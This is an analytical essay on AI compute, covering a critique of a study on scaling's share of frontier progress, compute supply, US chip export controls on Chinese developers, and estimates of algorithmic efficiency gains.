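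OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, within the study's first period, and it was far more capable than Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 could have had the top score only if GPT-4 was missing from that period's data. It may be missing because MMLU-Pro did not exist until June 2024, and by then testers had little reason to test the original GPT-4.

The study's figure for GPT-4.5's training compute is 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27. Epoch AI gives 6.4 × 10^25, a low-precision estimate inferred from benchmark scores. Its hardware estimate is better evidence, at between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. If each chip achieved 30% of a peak of 10^15 operations a second, the total was between 0.9 × 10^26 and 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The study's figure is 9 to 43 times higher than that, and eight times the size of Grok 4's training run, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known, at about 5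 × 10^26 FLOP.

The study took its estimates for closed models from *Models Table*, a spreadsheet on the website LifeArchitect.ai. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, the table counts all the weights. Training compute depends on the weights used for each token, so calculating it from the total gives too high a figure. The estimate for GPT-4.5 may be too high for this reason.

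The next table shows how much the estimated growth in compute up to GPT-4.5 depends on these choices. For GPT-4, the first column uses the figures in the same website's *GPT 4*, 1.76 trillion weights and 16 trillion tokens, and the second uses Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Starting model | With the study's source | With Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 5,000-fold | 120- to 540-fold |
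| GPT-4 | 24-fold | 4- to 20-fold |

Including GPT-4 makes the larger difference. The lower right-hand figure also fits OpenAI's intention. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes the company's chief system architect as saying the team was aiming for "another 10x jump".

By the study's coefficients, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.8 to the log-odds, and shared advances added 0.7 over the whole period. Compute and technique may therefore have contributed about equally between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. This is a rough calculation, because correcting the data would also change the coefficients. The large negative entry for factors specific to GPT-4.5 is another reason to doubt the data. Mertens and colleagues interpret it as inefficiency, but overstating the model's compute would have the same effect, because the model would seem to perform badly for the compute it used.

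### The authors' checks

Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the outside estimates are very uncertain, and they repeated the analysis without them. Of the 793 models that remained, DeepSeek V3 scored highest, at 73.2%. Scale still contributed the most, at +1.5, compared with +0.7 for shared advances.

Unfortunately, this check appears to have the same flaw. It puts DeepSeek V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what one gets by counting all of its roughly 685 billion weights. The model uses only 37 billion for each token, which implies about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI also puts it in the range of 10^24. On that figure, compute grew about 4-fold from Llama 2 rather than 80-fold, and scale would explain only about a quarter of the rise in log-odds. (The table for this check also contains an error. It gives a total rise of 2.5, though going from 30.2% to 73.2% is a rise of 1.8.)

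Other checks are more reassuring. The main results hardly changed when the researchers used differently shaped curves or replaced the three long periods with quarterly ones. They found no significant change over time in the effect of compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, scale explained 75% of the first top model's performance and 73% of the last one's. None of these checks addresses the absence of GPT-4 or how the study counts weights.

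One of the paper's secondary regressions, which covers only the 61 largest models from major developers, gives technique a bigger role. The coefficient on compute falls to 0.467 and the term for the last period rises to 0.799, so the conversion formula gives a shared gain of about 51-fold instead of 7.5-fold. That figure is shaky, because the sample is small and overstated compute for the biggest models would by itself lower the coefficient, but it comes from the models closest to the frontier.

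The study and the Llama 3 comparison both support the claim that more compute makes better models. The 88% figure is much less well supported. A policymaker who relied on it would expect a cap on training compute to stop nearly all progress at the frontier, and the evidence does not show that it would.

### Better models without bigger training runs

The study has a serious gap in that it left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1. It excluded them because its data do not cover the compute they use while answering. Adding them to the analysis made frontier progress appear less dependent on scale, although scale remained the largest factor.

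*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, on which GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 took nearly two years and roughly ten times the compute. The gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was slightly larger, took about six months, and probably involved a smaller training run, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

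Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. The compute used in the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, but those runs did not always produce the best models. A legal cap of 10^26 FLOP on each training run, nearly five times GPT-4's total, would have allowed most of the leading models of those years.

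Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Reinforcement learning for reasoning then made extra post-training compute much more valuable. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would match its performance. The exact saving is uncertain and varies between benchmarks.

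Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not have enough time, post-training data or compute for experiments to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. OpenAI's projected spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller.

The hardware for a bigger final run was also within reach. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that, by December 2025, the largest data centre could complete more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. The size of the final run therefore does not seem to have held OpenAI back in 2025. Its total supply of compute may well have done so, because experiments, training and customer use all draw on the same limited supply of chips.

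Post-training may not keep delivering gains for little extra computing power. The computing power it uses started as a very small share of the training total and, by one estimate, has been growing tenfold every four months. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that this growth could not continue for much more than a year, because post-training would soon account for a large part of all training compute. Further gains would then require larger training runs again, unless developers found another improvement that needed little compute.

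### What limits the supply of compute

A developer with enough money can get more compute, but large orders take longer to fill. Epoch AI compiled approximate lead times in an analysis that used mid-2025 spending figures.

| Investment in compute | What the developer needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased chips | About 6 months |
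| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. Some builders are much faster, such as xAI, which finished the first stage of its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Investors also hesitate to commit hundreds of billions of dollars before they know what the last investment earned, so they tend to expand in steps, and each step takes longer as lead times grow.

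On this basis Epoch AI expected growth in compute to slow, but it has not yet slowed for the leading companies. At the time of that analysis, OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2-fold a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put the growth at 3-fold for OpenAI and 4-fold for Anthropic. The biggest cloud companies are on course to invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

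Computing power nevertheless appears scarce for the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The hourly rental price of an AI chip had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on compute in all of 2025. However, much of the demand for compute comes from serving customers, not from training.

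### The leading laboratories' share

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five leading American developers were using for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
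| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together, the five companies had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world total depends on how quickly buyers install new chips, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) could only estimate. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation and the five had 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were in operation and the five had 51%. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems and other uses. Monitoring only these five companies would leave roughly half of the world's AI compute, or more, unobserved.

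In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their holdings every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, with little share left to gain, they could grow only about as fast as chip production. For their computing power to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

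## A test of scarcity: Chinese developers under chip controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers have capable researchers, ample data and access to published methods, so the controls come close to an experiment in which only compute is scarce. In late 2026 the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about six to nine months. Some observers take this short lag as evidence that compute matters less than people claim, while others think Chinese developers got access to advanced chips despite the controls.

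### The controls and the rule of November 2026

The US government restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2019 and of AI chips in 2022, and it tightened the chip controls in each of the next three years, according to the think tank CNAS (2025). In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that capped chip exports to most countries, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then relaxed the controls on exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips, which officials now review case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that exports to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries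 have also needed a licence since 2023, a requirement the bureau confirmed in May 2026.

A Chinese company could still rent advanced chips in another country. The bureau moved to stop this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

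The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Running at 30% of peak speed, that many chips would take nearly ten months to do the 5.8 × 10^24 operations that trained Kimi K2.5. That many chips is enough for small projects but not for training a flagship model in a reasonable time. Sites that share work over a network count as one data centre. A company could in principle still rent from several unconnected sites and run separate experiments at each, but a single large training run needs chips that work together.

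Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when the buyer is American. It is too early for any model to reflect the change, so the available evidence concerns the older controls, which were easier to evade.

### How much less compute China has

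Estimates of the American advantage in computing power run from about sixfold to tenfold, depending on what they compare. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, put the gap between the five largest developers on each side at about tenfold in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*. For the two countries as a whole, Parrack (2026) gives nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*. Dan Wang gives roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026). *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, compares the chips installed in the US with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and starts from a ratio of about six to one.

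Chinese factories supply little of this compute. In June 2026 testimony, David Feith cited an estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, or 1% to 2% of the US figure of 6.89 million. He also said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely primarily on Nvidia chips, according to Blablová and Rahman in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

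A country with perhaps a seventh of America's compute and a fiftieth of its chip production must be getting most of its compute from abroad. (The comparison is loose, since the first figure is a stock and the second is one year's output, from one company on the Chinese side.)

### How the controls leaked

Chinese firms bought some of their chips legally. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) criticized officials for taking months to act on warnings while chips well suited to running models kept flowing to China. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* objected to orders from three Chinese firms for more than 1.3 million H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip that the controls then allowed. The orders would have more than doubled China's stock of H20s.

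Most people thought renting was also legal, and Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's assertions about the status of earlier rentals "contestable". In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Each of these is more powerful than an H100, so the deal was at least 20 times the size of the new threshold. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their leading models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*. Chinese customers have reserved much of that region's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years, which the November rule could cut short.

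Smuggling is harder to measure. The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials investigated for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department, and that it held off blacklisting Megaspeed for months. The department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its blacklist in late November 2026. Days later, The Business Times reported in *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) that a data centre in China linked to a Megaspeed executive contained banned equipment, including a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

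The US government says that Moonshot bought systems with Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips and rented time on foreign clouds to train its models, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026). *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips. Moonshot disputes the documents. Even if they are genuine, the servers would be too few to train a flagship model, since 32 servers usually hold 256 chips.

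Prices may be the best guide to how scarce chips are. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that sellers in Shenzhen openly offered B300 servers in November 2026 for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. Smugglers still get chips into the country, but if they could bring in as many as developers wanted, competition would push the price down towards the American price plus the cost and risk of smuggling. A developer that could cheaply make up for missing chips with better algorithms would not pay five times the American price, so compute is a binding constraint on any developer that does.

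However, the buyers may want the chips to serve customers rather than to train models, and prices may have jumped because of events that month. Downing (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that Nvidia was imposing a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers on its overseas cloud partners, and that the black-market price had already surged to $2.8 million.

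### How far behind Chinese models are

On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by a fairly steady margin. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a report from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, uses the same index and puts the lag at about seven months. That is close to Epoch AI's October 2026 figure for open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese.

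Other estimates, such as CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, are similar. Jake Sullivan, the former US national security adviser, spoke of a lead of about six months in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Wang's figure in November was six to nine months. The last two figures are judgements by informed people who had probably seen many of the same benchmarks, so they add less confirmation than two independent estimates would.

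Observers disagree more about whether the gap is narrowing. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* cites a 2026 Stanford University study that found China rapidly closing the gap, and Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, took the same view in July. But Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said the gap may be "actually widening". These changes are a few months at most, and the choice of benchmark alone can shift an estimate by that much.

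### How long a lag a compute deficit should cause

A lag of seven months sounds short for a developer with a tenth of the compute. Whether it is short depends on how fast the frontier moves. Suppose both sides use the same methods, and one always has a fixed fraction of the other's compute. The poorer side then reaches each level of effective compute after a delay of:

delay in years = log(compute ratio) / log(annual growth in effective compute)

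| Annual growth in effective compute | Delay from a sevenfold deficit | Delay from a tenfold deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 15 months | 17 months |
| 15-fold | 9 months | 10 months |

The first row counts only Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in frontier training compute. The second also assumes a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms and data, though estimates of that gain vary enormously. With both gains, the expected delay is nine or ten months, only slightly longer than the lag observers report.

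The calculation is crude because it treats the gap in total compute as the gap in training runs and assumes that Chinese developers learn of every new method immediately. Epoch AI's speculative figures for early reasoning models do fit a tenfold gap in training compute, with 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. Still, when the frontier advances this quickly, even a severe shortage of compute sets a follower back by less than a year or two, so a short lag is poor evidence that compute doesn't matter.

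### Epoch AI's argument from a tenfold deficit

In April 2026 Epoch AI argued that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the frontier. More compute makes better models, so these developers need to use theirs more efficiently than the leaders do. But if a new algorithm doubles what everybody gets from a chip, the gap is still tenfold. Only gains that help the developers with less compute much more than the leaders can close it. Epoch AI considered invention, copying and distillation, and judged that none of them helps those developers enough.

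Scarcity can encourage invention. DeepSeek developed several methods that save compute or memory, and a company with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. But developers need compute to find out whether an idea works at scale. Some ideas also save more compute in larger training runs. Epoch AI argues that this is true of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. It adds that scaling laws, reasoning models and modern Transformer-based language models all came from OpenAI and Google. This is weaker evidence that compute helps invention than it looks, because a company that invents something important also attracts money for chips.

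AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also doubts that China could out-invent the US. It argues that algorithmic secrets constantly leak in both directions, which keeps either country from gaining much of an advantage, and that algorithmic progress depends partly on compute. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 could be a counterexample if tests confirm the company's claims about its new design. American companies would then have strong reason to adopt the design, if they can work out what it is.

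The case for copying is stronger, since several developers produced reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI has three replies. First, even a follower that learned every secret on the day of a release would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leaders would advance in that time. Second, MiniMax and Zhipu still spend more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not spared them from doing research. Third, the leaders copy too, especially from open models. This last reply is the weakest, because a leader usually has less to learn from a follower than the reverse. The exchange probably favours the follower, though nobody has measured by how much.

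Epoch AI accepts that distillation favours the follower, though probably by less than tenfold. By the formula above, if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a threefold saving would cut the delay caused by a tenfold compute deficit from ten months to about five.

Epoch AI's argument is weakest where it weighs each gain separately against the full tenfold gap, because efficiency gains multiply. If copying gave followers a twofold advantage and distillation a fourfold one, together they would make up for an eightfold deficit. The actual combined gain would be smaller, since a distilled model picks up some of what its teacher's developers discovered and the two gains overlap. Still, several moderate advantages could close most of the gap, and Epoch AI says it cannot rule this out. Its conclusion is more convincing as a claim about overtaking the leaders, because neither copying nor distillation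 can take a developer past the model it learns from.

### The case that compute binds less tightly

In July 2025 CNAS expected the capability gap to widen if technical trends held and the controls increasingly hindered China. More than a year later, most estimates show the gap holding steady or narrowing. Sceptics can argue that if compute were as decisive as the controls' supporters believe, four years of restrictions should have had a clearer effect.

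One explanation is that the controls did not make the shortage much worse. Epoch AI weakly guesses that the overall compute gap has not changed much over time, which fits the record of legal sales, rentals and smuggling. A constant gap in compute should keep Chinese models a constant distance behind American ones. The America First Policy Institute takes the same steady lag as evidence of distillation, with each Chinese release following a few months after an attack on an American model. Both explanations predict a steady lag, so the lag can't be used to choose between them.

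Another answer is that chip controls do damage that benchmarks do not measure. RAND argues that export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than they affect any single training run. A company short of chips can protect its flagship model by cutting back elsewhere. DeepSeek seems to have done this in November 2026, when users reported daily caps and long conversations being cut off (Lim 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). Its next model might score as well as it would have with more chips, while the company serves fewer people and runs fewer experiments.

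The lag also has causes other than chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers compete on more than frontier capability, because of both industry constraints and Beijing's priorities. A company that aims for cheap, widely used models will trail at the frontier even with plenty of compute. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed Chinese laboratories' lack of compute to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025 alone. Chinese developers would have had less compute than their American rivals even without the controls, so the controls account for only part of the deficit.

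### What the developers say

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, denied that a lack of money was holding his company back. The Institute for Progress quotes him as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Tang Jie's comment about a widening gap supports the same view. Both men run companies that would gain if Washington lifted the controls. Anthropic, which would gain if Washington tightened them, calls the controls a success and attributes China's closeness to the frontier to talent, loopholes and distillation.

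Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expects this gap to grow to 12 months or longer if it loses its overseas compute, The Business Times reported in November 2026. This is a forecast from anonymous sources, made before any such loss, but it suggests that Moonshot sees no easy substitute for the chips it rents.

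Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to 12 would add about three months to its average lag rather than double it, if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. Its newest model would be six months old on average, instead of three. The lag would grow by more if the models also got worse for lack of experiments. Nobody has published what share of Moonshot's compute is overseas, so the forecast cannot be converted into an estimate of how much each chip matters.

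### Scenarios to 2030

Rhodium Group modelled how US policy could change the gap in compute. In its first scenario, the Trump administration takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big US cloud providers. In the second, the administration strictly enforces controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 exports. The table gives American compute as a multiple of the compute available to Chinese firms.

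| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking expands strongly | 2030, if it expands weakly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through US companies | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 5 | 17 |

American policy makes a large difference in 2027. By 2030 Chinese chip production matters more, at least under strict enforcement, where successful Chinese factories would cut the ratio from 17 to 5. The gap would also be fivefold under lenient controls if the factories were unsuccessful. Opponents of the controls, including Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that tighter rules would speed up Chinese self-reliance. If so, the factories are more likely to succeed by 2030 under strict controls than under lenient ones.

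Rhodium Group's ratios measure compute, not capability. Under the earlier formula, if effective compute grew 15-fold a year, a threefold gap would mean a lag of about five months and a 17-fold gap about 13 months. If growth slowed to fivefold a year, the lags would be about eight and 21 months. These estimates may understate the advantage of having more compute. Both Epoch AI and Parrack expect extra compute to become more valuable as AI systems do more of the research, because whoever has more chips can run more of those systems.

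### Two restrictions at once

The new rule on overseas rental should provide a clearer test than the earlier controls, but it arrived in the same year as the crackdown on distillation, which makes their effects hard to separate. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, for example, is late, and the source who partly blamed the safeguards against distillation also thinks the new rule could delay the model further.

The two shortages also affect each other. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes smuggling, remote access and distillation as parallel ways for Chinese developers to overcome their compute deficit. A company that loses chips has more reason to distil, and if it can no longer distil, it needs more chips for its own research. Losing both at once could therefore hurt more than the two separate losses added together, and a slowdown in 2027 would not show which loss mattered.

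Comparing companies may help separate the effect of losing chips from that of losing American models' answers. Alibaba and ByteDance have relied heavily on overseas data centres, and neither was among the three companies that Anthropic accused of distillation in February 2026. If their progress slows after the grace period ends on 17 February 2027, the loss of chips would be the likelier cause.

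## Algorithmic progress

Chinese developers can stay within months of the frontier partly because the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling. If new ideas alone cause that fall, a developer can make up for a shortage of chips with good researchers, and limits on compute become less effective every year. But if the ideas pay off only in large training runs, they are a poor substitute for chips. There is some evidence for both. Estimates of the fall range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year, and in the most detailed experiments, most of the gain from better designs came from two changes that help large models more than small ones.

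### Efficiency gains and effective compute

An efficiency gain is the training compute that an old method needs to reach some level of performance, divided by what a new method needs to reach the same level. If the old method needs 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain score and the new one needs 2 × 10^24, the gain is fivefold. A developer that uses 10^25 FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, because the old method would have needed that much to produce an equally good model.

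The last step assumes that the gain is the same size at every scale, which is often false. Epoch AI notes that the step also fails for distillation, because distillation only helps a developer reach capabilities that already exist. A fivefold gain from distillation is therefore worth less at the frontier than a fivefold gain from a better design.

### How long catching up takes

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and no prospect of more can match the leader's current model once methods have become ten times as efficient. This takes log(10) / log(yearly gain) years. The last column of the table assumes that the leader's training compute meanwhile grows fivefold a year, as it has since 2020.

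| Yearly efficiency gain | Time to reach today's frontier | Leader's compute advantage by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 290-fold |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 50-fold |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 25-fold |

As the last column shows, shared progress brings a fixed capability within the follower's reach without closing the gap. (A follower whose compute grows as fast as the leader's does better, which is why the estimated delay for Chinese developers was only about ten months.)

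For a government worried about one dangerous capability, the relevant measure is how fast the compute needed to reach that capability falls. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that they would have to keep lowering legal thresholds for training compute, and that dangerous models might eventually need so little compute that nobody could monitor it. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about four years if efficiency improved threefold a year, or in just over one year if it improved sixtyfold a year.

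### Why the estimates differ

The older standard figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues later made a new estimate using the capability scale they had built from 38 benchmarks. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covered models from 2023 to 2025 and tracked the least compute that had been used to reach each of several capability levels. Epoch AI gave its best guess in February 2026, after reviewing these studies. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP.

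| Source | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Patel and Han | 1.6-fold | 1.5 to 1.65 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable. The first two are 95% intervals and the next two are 80% intervals. MIRI's range surrounds an overall guess of 20-fold. Patel and Han's range is much narrower because it covers only the random error in their own experiment.

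The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 2024 study covers only pretraining and ends before reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models were equivalent to a tenfold efficiency gain on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's own guess includes post-training, so it should be higher than the study's.

MIRI also measures a different quantity, which is how fast others can catch up with an existing capability, often with the help of distillation. Mertens and colleagues have data on both. In their data, shared advances produced a 7.5-fold gain, or about 3.5-fold a year, which is close to the 2024 figure. The least compute that a major developer used to reach a modest score fell 50-fold.

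MIRI's method is simple but fragile. It uses only the model that needed the least compute at each capability level, so a single model whose compute was underestimated can determine the trend. The yearly gains at individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, with a median of 16-fold. The 60-fold figure is a subjectively weighted average.

A critic objected that the result depended on two wasteful models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people think Meta and xAI used a great deal of compute on these models to make up for weak methods, which would make any efficient successor look like a large advance. When Aaron Scher, who wrote the analysis, removed both models, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, so the critic withdrew the claim. A related problem remains, because nobody outside OpenAI has a good compute figure for o1, which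 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. Still, the critic and Scher ended up with similar forecasts for the following year. The critic's forecast implied a 13-fold fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of capability, and Scher's a 20-fold fall. The compute needed to catch up therefore seems likely to fall by well over threefold a year, at least on benchmarks, which developers can train towards.

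The 2024 statistical study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time, which is clearly false. Its lead author, Anson Ho, concedes in his February essay for Epoch AI that correcting this could make the estimated rate of progress much lower. He also questions his own best guess of tenfold yearly progress, because it would mean a millionfold gain in efficiency in the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have broadly similar designs. Better data may explain much of the difference, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. The other explanation is that some designs become more valuable as compute grows.

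### Ideas that need scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the second explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The models were tiny, with at most 29 million weights, but the researchers trained a range of sizes to see how quickly each design improved with compute.

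The transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. In the paper's first version, as Epoch AI reports it, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 (7.9 and 29 in the revised version). By the first version's figures, each tenfold increase in compute between those two points multiplied the advantage by about 2.6. Extrapolating that trend to 10^23 FLOP gives an advantage of about 14,000-fold, and adding other improvements brings the extrapolated total above 20,000-fold.

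That extrapolation extends the line another six powers of ten beyond the LSTM experiments, which stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so a small error in its slope produces a very large error in the result. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that the same experiment showed a gain of about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 28-fold at 10^17. A line through those points reaches only about 3,000-fold at 10^23. The researchers also revised their total for 2012 to 2023 from 6,930-fold, in the version that Tadepalli cites, to 3,360-fold. Gundlach and colleagues add that they found little research on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

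It is more certain that the advantage grows with scale than how much it grows. The paper cites an earlier study of speech models, which also found that transformers gained more from extra compute than LSTMs did.

The paper identifies one other change that matters more in larger runs. Until 2022 many developers followed a formula that put too much of any extra compute into larger models and too little into more training data. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected this formula. The correction made little difference in small runs, but at the scale of 2023 it gave an estimated 3.7-fold gain. The transformer and this correction together account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms. The other changes the researchers tested, such as new activation functions and ways of normalising numbers inside the model, mostly gave gains of less than twofold each, and their combined gain was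 smaller than their separate effects would suggest.

Very little algorithmic progress remains after excluding the gains that depend on scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the remainder at 2.6-fold over the 11 years to 2023, or about 9% a year. This estimate also excludes better data and post-training, so it understates total software progress.

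The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Suppose a developer uses the same design, a mixture-of-experts transformer, in ever larger training runs. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but according to the paper it is always twice that of an ordinary transformer, so it shows no growth by that comparison. An analyst who used the LSTM comparison would record rapid algorithmic progress even though the developer had invented nothing new.

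### Who benefits from them

Ideas like the transformer favour whoever has the most compute. Using the paper's first version, Forethought compares two paths from 2017 to 2025. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold on the path of growing compute that notable models followed, but 155-fold for someone whose compute stayed at 10^18 FLOP, and almost all of that smaller gain came from the single switch to transformers. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months on the first path and every 13 months on the second. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from ten years of better hardware.

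Poorer developers may also have trouble recognising such ideas, since a great one can look ordinary in a small test. The Epoch AI guest article *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

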